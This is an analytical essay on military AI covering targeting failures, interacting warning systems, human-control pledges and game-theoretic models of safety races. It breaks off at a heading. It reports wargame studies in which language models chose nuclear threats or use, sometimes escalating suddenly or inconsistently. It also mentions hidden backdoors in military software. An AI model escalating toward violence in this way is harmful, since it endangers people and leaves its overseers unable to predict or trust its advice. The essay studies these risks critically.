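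A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council published a report that found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It judged that the failure to update and verify the information on the school "went beyond negligence". The US government rejects this assessment. The mission is not a court, and the findings reported in the press concern what US forces failed to verify, regardless of the tools they used.

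Several people each had the authority to stop the Minab strike, but the other conditions for human control were missing. These people lacked information that their own government had, the preparation was rushed, and some of them misunderstood what the software did.

### When AI improves control

Minab can also support the case for more AI. A program that compared every listed site with recent imagery and public maps might have detected the football pitch. According to NDTV, targeting experts told Bloomberg in June that they hoped for such automated checks, with people reviewing whatever the software flagged. The Decoder reports that the military also expects AI to close the gaps between systems that hid the analyst's note. Software can search more sources than any staff officer and can leave commanders more time to think.

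The benefit of an automated check depends on whether the software actually performs it and how people respond to it. Suppose ten sites on a target list are civilian, and careful analysts working alone find eight of them. An automated check that finds nine in ten, and whose mistakes are independent of the analysts', would reduce the number missed from two to an average of 0.2. Even if the check made the analysts so complacent that they found only three of the ten themselves, an average of 0.7 would be missed, which is still fewer than careful analysts miss alone. But if the analysts become that complacent because they wrongly believe the software performs the check, they miss seven. Some staff at Central Command seem to have had this mistaken belief.

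These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. A check that relies on the same out-of-date image as the analysts will repeat their mistake. A ministry should also measure the software's accuracy before letting it replace a human check. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. The data are too old to describe the present system, but they show that software can be less accurate than human analysts.

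Faster software gives reviewers more time only if commanders let them keep the time it saves. If software cuts the preparation of a target from 60 minutes to ten, staff have 50 more minutes to examine it, but they lose that time if headquarters asks for six times as many targets. In the preparations for the Iran campaign, the military seems to have used the faster software to meet a tighter deadline.

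In an experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), wrong advice from an algorithm harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. An analyst who writes down what they think a building is before opening the software's recommendation keeps some independence, and this takes a few minutes.

Missile defence may leave no time for such a review, but people can still control the system beforehand by deciding what it may treat as a threat, where it may fire and when it is switched to automatic. The definition of an anti-radiation missile that led to the Tornado being shot down was one such decision, and the people who wrote it had far more than a minute to do so.

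## When rival states' AI systems interact

A state can carefully choose and thoroughly test the rules for an automatic system and still not know how they will interact with a rival's. Two warning systems may each work as designed and still produce a crisis together. Neither state can find this problem alone, because it depends partly on software and procedures that the other keeps secret.

### From a false warning to a crisis

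In a hypothetical example, nuclear-armed rivals A and B each use AI to combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into an estimate of whether the other is preparing to attack.

1. B moves fuel trucks to a missile base for an exercise. A's developers had few examples of such exercises to train on, and A's software issues a warning.
2. A's rules let the system start protective measures at this level of warning without waiting for a decision. Mobile missile launchers leave their garrisons and crews prepare bombers for take-off. A can reverse all of this, and nobody has fired anything.
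3. B's software detects the launchers leaving. Launchers do leave their garrisons before an attack, so B's software issues a warning too.
4. B disperses its own launchers and sends submarines to sea.
5. A's software detects these movements and raises its estimate. A's leaders, who are only now reaching their command post, hear that a second sign of attack has confirmed the first.

Both systems detected events correctly, but it is a mistake to treat B's dispersal as independent evidence of an attack, because A caused it. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 1,000, and each sign is 50 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The first sign raises the chance to about 5 per cent, and a second, independent sign would raise it to about 71 per cent. But if B would have dispersed its launchers in response to A's alert whether or not it planned to attack, the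 dispersal is not evidence of an attack, and the chance is still about 5 per cent.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. The dilemma long predates AI, but automation shortens the time between steps, leaving less opportunity for people to ask whether their own side caused what they are seeing. The two states' alert systems become tightly coupled even though nobody connected them.

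A simple model shows why A can't find the problem by testing its own system. Let a be how far A raises its alert level when B raises its own by one step, and b how far B raises its level when A does the same. After each full round of responses, a false alarm is ab times its previous size, so it fades if ab is below 1 and grows if ab is above 1. Suppose A tests its system against a simulated opponent and finds that a is 0.8, which looks cautious. If b is 1.2, then ab is 0.96 and the alarm slowly fades. If b is 1.5, then ab is 1.2 and the alarm grows about sixfold in ten rounds, even though A's system is the same. In reality, alert levels have a ceiling and people can step in, so the model shows only which way a crisis tends to move. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, modelled arms races with similar equations before the Second World War.

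Something like this may have happened in 1983. The Soviet Union was running an intelligence programme, RYaN, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. According to a US government review completed in 1990, it included a computer model with about 40,000 weighted items of data. Soviet officers abroad also had lists of signs to report, such as lights on late at night in government buildings, and some reported them without believing that an attack was coming. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, noticed the unusual activity but advised against raising the US alert level. In the model's terms, he kept *a* close to zero. The review called his decision fortunate, since he did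 not know how worried Moscow might be. Historians still dispute how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

### The flash crash of May 2010

A better-recorded case of automatic systems interacting comes from financial markets. At one point on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares was down about 9 per cent for the day, mostly because of a fall that took a few minutes. The index regained most of that fall within half an hour.

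The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a fund company's sale of 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds, which pushed up the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

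High volume usually means plenty of willing buyers, but here much of it came from programs trading the same contracts back and forth, partly in reaction to the selling. A's software makes a similar error when it treats B's reaction as confirmation. Each firm could have tested its program on past data without finding a fault. However, the exchange disputed how much the fund's program had contributed, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader whose fake orders they said had added to the fall.

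The analogy does not extend to how the crash ended. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The regulators obtained records from all sides, published an explanation within five months and introduced trading halts for individual shares. Rival states have no common authority that could pause both sides' alerts or examine their logs, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. They have hotlines, but a leader has to decide to use one and the other side has to believe the message.

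The analogy exaggerates the danger in another respect. Trading programs complete thousands of deals before anyone checks them, but launchers and submarines take hours to move. Leaders also have strong reasons to hesitate before a nuclear war. No state has acknowledged letting AI order alert measures, as A does in the example.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play state leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries, while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than violent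 ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete.

A later paper, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), reports that two simple, non-technical changes to this kind of wargame greatly reduced escalation. If so, the results depended on both the models and how the researchers set them up. A state could make such changes to its own models but not to its rival's.

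Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed simulation in February 2026, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

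In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After a model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal, as GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

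Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate a technical failure or a disobeyed order. The opponent could not tell that the action was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less aggressive but still extreme action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. A state's well-tested AI system might similarly start an all-out war that it had not chosen.

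Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. The games had winners, and some scenarios presented a model's opportunity as possibly its last. The instructions cast one leader as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have been faithful role-play. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the effect of the deadline is hard to isolate. There were only twenty-one games, and no people played them for comparison.

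Six months later, in a larger study called *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but chose to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

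The models' answers also changed when the same question was repeated. All five attempts agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers varied by country too, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues caution that some such differences may reflect real differences in doctrine. Advice this inconsistent would make a state harder for its rival to predict, and the state's own officers might not notice the inconsistency unless they asked the same question several times.

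Nuclear use appeared in under 2 per cent of answers in one study and 95 per cent of games in Payne's, partly because one counted single answers and the other counted whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, just under half of the games would have included it. The rest of the gap could come from having an opponent that retaliates, from the wider range of nuclear options in Payne's games, or from the different models and scenarios. To find out how much is due to interaction, researchers would have to run the same models through the same scenarios both as single questions and as games.

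Few studies compare the models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. They cite an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

These experiments mainly show that a model's restraint in one setting does not reliably predict its restraint in another. They are not evidence of how a military would use AI in a crisis. The models worked from short, invented briefings, no staff questioned them, and their answers could not harm anyone. A military system would have different instructions, documents and tools, and people could reject its advice.

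### How AI can affect nuclear decisions without launching anything

Leaders who keep sole authority to launch still depend on others to tell them what is happening. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track missiles. If AI determines which signals reach a president and how certain they look, it affects the decision before the president starts to consider it.

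AI can also shape which options commanders consider. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that software will give commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out the more creative ones. Automation bias would make them less likely to look beyond the list.

AI used in conventional war can have nuclear consequences too. Targeting software may select radars and command posts that also serve a rival's nuclear forces, and the rival could mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack. Kimball says India made this kind of attack on nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, though India has denied hitting a nuclear site.

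Conventional and nuclear systems are also becoming more closely linked. The Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces relies on AI to analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A faulty AI estimate in the conventional network could then reach nuclear commanders even if no one had installed AI in a nuclear system.

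### What states have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of these promises, which vary in scope.

| State | Commitment | Does it cover warning and analysis? |
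|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) | Yes, through "informing" |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the US) | Yes, where "critical" |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the US); human control of all relevant weapons systems (2025) | Not stated |
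| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) | Not stated |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use; endorsed a 2024 summit document with wording like Britain's and France's | Yes, through the summit document |

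If a promise covers only the decision, software can still produce everything the decision is based on. The wording that includes "informing" covers more, but its requirements are unclear. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop applies to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise their targets. It does not specify what a person must do to be in the loop for an intelligence estimate, and an officer who simply forwards the software's conclusion might qualify. On a narrow reading, A's automatic dispersal of launchers would break few of these promises, because moving a launcher is not a decision to use it.

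Agreeing on definitions will be difficult. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not define it. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. It also cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the United States, China and Russia were discussing human control around their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen.

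The declaration from that summit promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. Press accounts of the declaration do not report a pledge on human control of nuclear weapons.

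### Whether better warning would prevent false alarms

AI might stop a crisis of this kind at the first step by recognising that B's fuel trucks are part of an exercise. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) accepts that AI improves strategic warning but cautions that it may also raise the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) supports using AI to strengthen human oversight, provided that people still exercise their own judgement in critical decisions.

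A false alarm in November 1979 gives this view some support. US warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Software could continuously compare the warning screens with the sensor data and flag a mismatch at once.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. That expectation didn't come from the satellite data. Developers could build it into software as a rule, but they can't foresee every such rule the software would need, and they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

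People may also make mistakes when their data is accurate. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending. Software that presented the information more clearly might have helped them. The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, blames Aegis for misidentifying the aircraft, which conflicts with the Navy's finding.

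Fewer false warnings would mean fewer chances for a crisis to start. But leaders may act faster on a system that is rarely wrong, so each remaining false warning could be more dangerous. Better sensors would also let B detect A's launchers sooner and more reliably once A had gone on alert, which could make b larger in the model even as false warnings became rarer.

States could answer part of the question by running their own tests. They could run recordings of past false alarms and ordinary days through the old and new software and count the false warnings. They would also have to add simulated attacks and count the misses, because software that fails to detect attacks could still produce few false warnings. They could also plant false warnings in exercises and compare how officers respond with and without AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe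 Reviews Are Critical* calls for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country, and those reviews could include such tests.

A state could not measure how a rival would respond, but it could find out how strong a response its own system can tolerate. If the strength of state A's response, a, is 0.8, a false alarm grows whenever the strength of state B's response, b, is above 1.25. A can work out that limit by itself, but would need B's cooperation to learn whether B exceeds it.

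## Models and experiments on how competition affects safety

A state that tests how its systems respond to a rival may field them later than a rival that skips the tests. If each side fears this, both may test less. This kind of competition, in which each side lowers its safeguards because it expects or fears that others will, is called a race to the bottom.

A race to the bottom differs from an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Two states can race to build missiles and still test every missile thoroughly. A security dilemma can also arise while every safeguard is working. People also weaken safeguards for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as a budget deadline or an impatient superior. One way to tell this apart from a race to the bottom is to ask whether the state would restore a safeguard if it knew that its rival had kept its own.

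Building the first atomic bomb probably involved both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations. The US government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany's bomb project had got. But fear of a German bomb cannot explain the unnecessary risks the US project kept taking after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

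Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish three dangers of a race to build AI far more capable than people: a state could be overtaken, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. A race to the bottom on safety mainly adds to the danger of losing control.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to field military AI carefully, with full testing, or fast, without it. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 5. If only one is fast, it gets 9 and its careful rival gets 1. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage and each gets 5 again. But each fast state also adds an expected disaster cost of x (the chance of a disaster times the damage) to both states. All these numbers are invented. With x = 2, the results are:

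| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| A is fast | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by being fast whether B is careful (7 against 5) or fast (1 against −1). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1 each, though each would have got 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both states understand the danger, because each counts the harm to itself but not the equal harm it imposes on its rival.

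Switching from careful to fast gains a state 4 − x, whatever its rival does, so both states prefer to be careful once x is above 4. Two fast states get 5 − 2x each, so the worst results come just below that threshold. A fairly dangerous technology can therefore do more harm than a very dangerous one. At x = 3.9, both states go fast and get −2.8 each, while at x = 4.1 both stay careful and get 5 each.

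In practice, leaders act on what they believe x to be. If x is really 5 but both think it is 2, both go fast and get −5. If only A knows that x is 5, A stays careful and gets −4, while B goes fast and gets 4. B's mistake lowers B's score by one point and A's by nine. Convincing only one government of the danger is not enough, because the other can still go fast and leave it with most of the loss.

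Shared belief matters in another way if one fast state creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing to it. With x = 6, a state facing a careful rival gets 5 by staying careful and 3 by going fast. A state facing a fast rival gets −5 by staying careful and −1 by going fast. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Two governments that understand the danger may still race because each doubts that the other understands it.

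### How information changes a race

The states in this game have equal abilities and only two options. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let both vary in *Racing to the Precipice*, where n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

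A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill usually matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, so all the teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the risk of disaster by ε. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

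s = μ/(en)

up to the maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less safe when there are more of them or they are more hostile, and safer when skill matters more.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is the most dangerous. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

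| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would win them the race or just make their own victory more dangerous. Making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when skill matters little and enmity is low.

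Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were almost completely ignorant, since nobody knew how hard the task was or which approach would work. Developers today compare their models on public tests, so they have a much better idea of who is ahead, although the tests don't cover rivals' unreleased models.

In this model the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck in a race between two states. If one state leads by d in performance, its chance of winning is

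1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. Cutting safety to gain a small lead is hardly worth the risk in the first case but very tempting in the second, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Whether public information is more dangerous than secrecy also depends on decisiveness. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. In one worked case, public information was more dangerous only when m was above about 6. Below that, secrecy was more dangerous because states that believed they were behind took risks they would not have taken if they had known the truth.

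Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of their missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with about 40 of its own. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a programme, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without testing them less. The paper gives one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, and these cases illustrate the model rather than test it.

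Two extensions of the model fit military AI better than a race with one winner. In one, the loser's system can also cause a disaster, as it could if both states fielded AI. Each state then spends less on safety, because its rival shares the benefit. In the other, states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Even a state that cares more than its rival cuts safety when it has to compete.

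A state that is behind its rival may still be cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state deploys a technology before learning to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back from doing this unless it catches up.

### Short races and long ones

The teams in these models work out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some always act safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything.

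In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything earned on the way. If all developers are unsafe, the prize arrives v times as fast but they keep it with a probability of only 1 − p. As a group they would do better to be safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/v

For a single developer the sum is different. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. If it meets both kinds equally often, it collects three times as much by being unsafe, and v times as fast. Safety spreads through the population only if 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, or

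p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without regulation. Between the two, they would all be better off developing safely but gradually stop doing so, as the two states do when x is below 4. Regulation helps in this range, but below 33 per cent it makes developers worse off.

That last result depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the developers' payoffs and leave out everyone else a disaster might harm. They found that the same thresholds hold if a setback also hurts the other developers, but those developers, unlike bystanders, still have a chance at the prize.

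In a long race, regular earnings matter more than the prize for winning. When the risk of a setback was 60 per cent, unsafe developers dominated short races, while safe developers and those who copied their rivals dominated long ones. This result is hard to apply to policy because nobody knows how long a military AI race would last, or whether it has a finishing line.

### The 2026 race experiment

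These models assume that people respond to competition in particular ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption on people recruited online. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant represented a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned 1 point each per round if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Both could see their positions, earnings and previous choices. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average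 of nine. Whoever had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each got 50.

Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For those who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group.

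Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and 64 per cent of the time in a 10 per cent group that the researchers added later.

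The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins 100 points instead of 50. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

The finding in the paper's title comes from further analysis the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. But in another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect for players who had just chosen Safe was less than half as large and no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

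The effect of falling behind was weaker still, and these results don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in another that left out what players had done in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates pointed the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

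The design also limits what we can learn from the experiment about competition. Every participant had a rival, so we can't compare their behaviour with that of people who had none. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the three groups at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and recruited different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. All the risk fell on the player who took it, whereas a military accident can harm other people. Players also acted alone, for a bonus of at most £5, with no staff, voters or allies to answer to. The experiment is useful evidence that people may match a rival's risky choices, but it provides little evidence about whether a defence ministry that is behind would test its weapons less.

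### How well the assumptions fit military AI

All of these models assume that greater safety means slower progress. Some safeguards clearly cause long delays, such as the Pentagon's 18-month vetting of Anthropic. Others, such as trying a software update on a few machines first, take only hours or days and can save much more time if the update is faulty. So competition probably puts the most pressure on slow safeguards whose benefits are hard to see.

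Corner-cutting in these models also depends on the winner gaining a great deal. In the two-state game, suppose a lone fast state gets 6 instead of 9, and its careful rival 4 instead of 1. The gain from going fast falls from 4 − x to 1 − x, and at x = 2 both states stay careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in the development of a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second does so little harm. The same is true of much military AI, since being six months behind a rival in planning software, for example, does not mean losing a war.

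Leaders may think differently about superintelligence, which some writers believe would let the first state to build it dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues note that others doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence, and others expect spying to erase any lead. But leaders who believe that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the world have a reason to race, even if they are wrong.

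The models' assumption that a disaster harms everyone fits an accidental nuclear war, but not most military accidents. If x fell only on outsiders, such as civilians in a third country, the gain from going fast would stay at 4 however large x became, and a selfish state would have no reason to hold back. The models can therefore understate the problem for systems whose errors mostly kill foreigners.

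Whether rivals can observe each other matters most when they compete repeatedly. Suppose two states play the game many times with x = 2, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, after which both stay fast for good. A state that goes fast first gets 7 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 5 each time. Staying careful gives at least as high an expected total if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least 58 per cent.

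For this to work, states would have to see each other's safeguards as well as their capabilities. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how thoroughly a state tested its software. Rendall and colleagues point out that even AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. States may also be able to trade restraint for something else. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because either side loses by breaking it.

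### Whether military AI is an arms race

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that there is no AI arms race, although military competition in AI carries real risks. Political scientists usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals that increase their forces or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He instead sees an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that use the technology best gain the advantage.

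The budget share is weaker evidence than it looks, because software costs little compared with ships and aircraft, and spending on AI inside a larger weapons programme may not be labelled as AI. The distinction is still useful because, if the hard part is learning to use AI well, a state gains less by fielding a system a few months early than it would in a race to a single invention.

Scharre warns that the perception of an arms race may lead rivals to cut corners on testing. In an article excerpted by CNAS (2019), he called this a greater danger to each country than falling behind. His argument is strongest if one fast state is enough to create the whole danger, as in the version of the game with x = 6. There, each state wants to do what it expects the other to do, so false talk of a race can start a real one. In the original game with x = 2, correcting such talk would change nothing, because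 each state gains by going fast even if it is sure its rival will be careful.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk in late 2025 and placed "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the estimate is not a forecast of mass deaths. It is also a summary of opinion, which the experts could not check against a record of past AI catastrophes.

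### The demand for reliable weapons

Armed forces have their own reason to resist a race to the bottom, because a weapon that fails in battle helps the enemy. A commenter on Armstrong and colleagues' model, in the online discussion *AI arms race*, similarly argued that developers have some incentive to be safe because their systems have to work in the real world.

The two-state game can include this incentive as r, the loss a fast state expects from failures of its own untested systems. Its rival does not share this loss. The gain from going fast becomes 4 − x − r, so at x = 2 an expected loss of 2 is enough to keep both states careful. If r is large, competition can improve testing, because each side wants weapons that work better than the other's.

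But military organisations do not always act on this incentive. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads, largely to save money rather than to keep up with a rival. The torpedo ran too deep and often exploded early or not at all. Submarine crews reported the faults, but the navy's weapons bureau at first blamed the crews, and the navy did not correct the main problems until late 1943, nearly two years after the US joined the war.

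A torpedo that hits a ship without exploding has obviously failed, but a backdoor or an omission from an intelligence summary may go unnoticed. Commanders are likely to give r too little weight when they cannot see a fault, when it appears only after they have changed posts, or when other people bear the harm.

They may also think a late system is worse than an unreliable one. Scharre told TIME that his worry about accidents with powerful AI is a minority view among national security officials, because "the national-security establishment tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors". That is one analyst's impression, but a commander who expects to lose without a new system may reasonably accept one that works only most of the time. The demand for reliability therefore does more to preserve tests of whether a weapon hits its target than tests for rare failures, hidden sabotage or harm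 to civilians.

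## What has happened to safeguards in the United States government

The United States publishes more about its military's use of AI than its main rivals do, so it is the best place to check whether competition weakens safeguards. For each change, the questions are whether a safeguard became weaker, whether officials gave competition as the reason, and whether something else could explain the change, such as domestic politics, frustration with slow procurement or corporate lobbying. A government can weaken a rule without repealing it, by letting an official waive it or by leaving too few people to carry it out.

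### The January 2026 strategy

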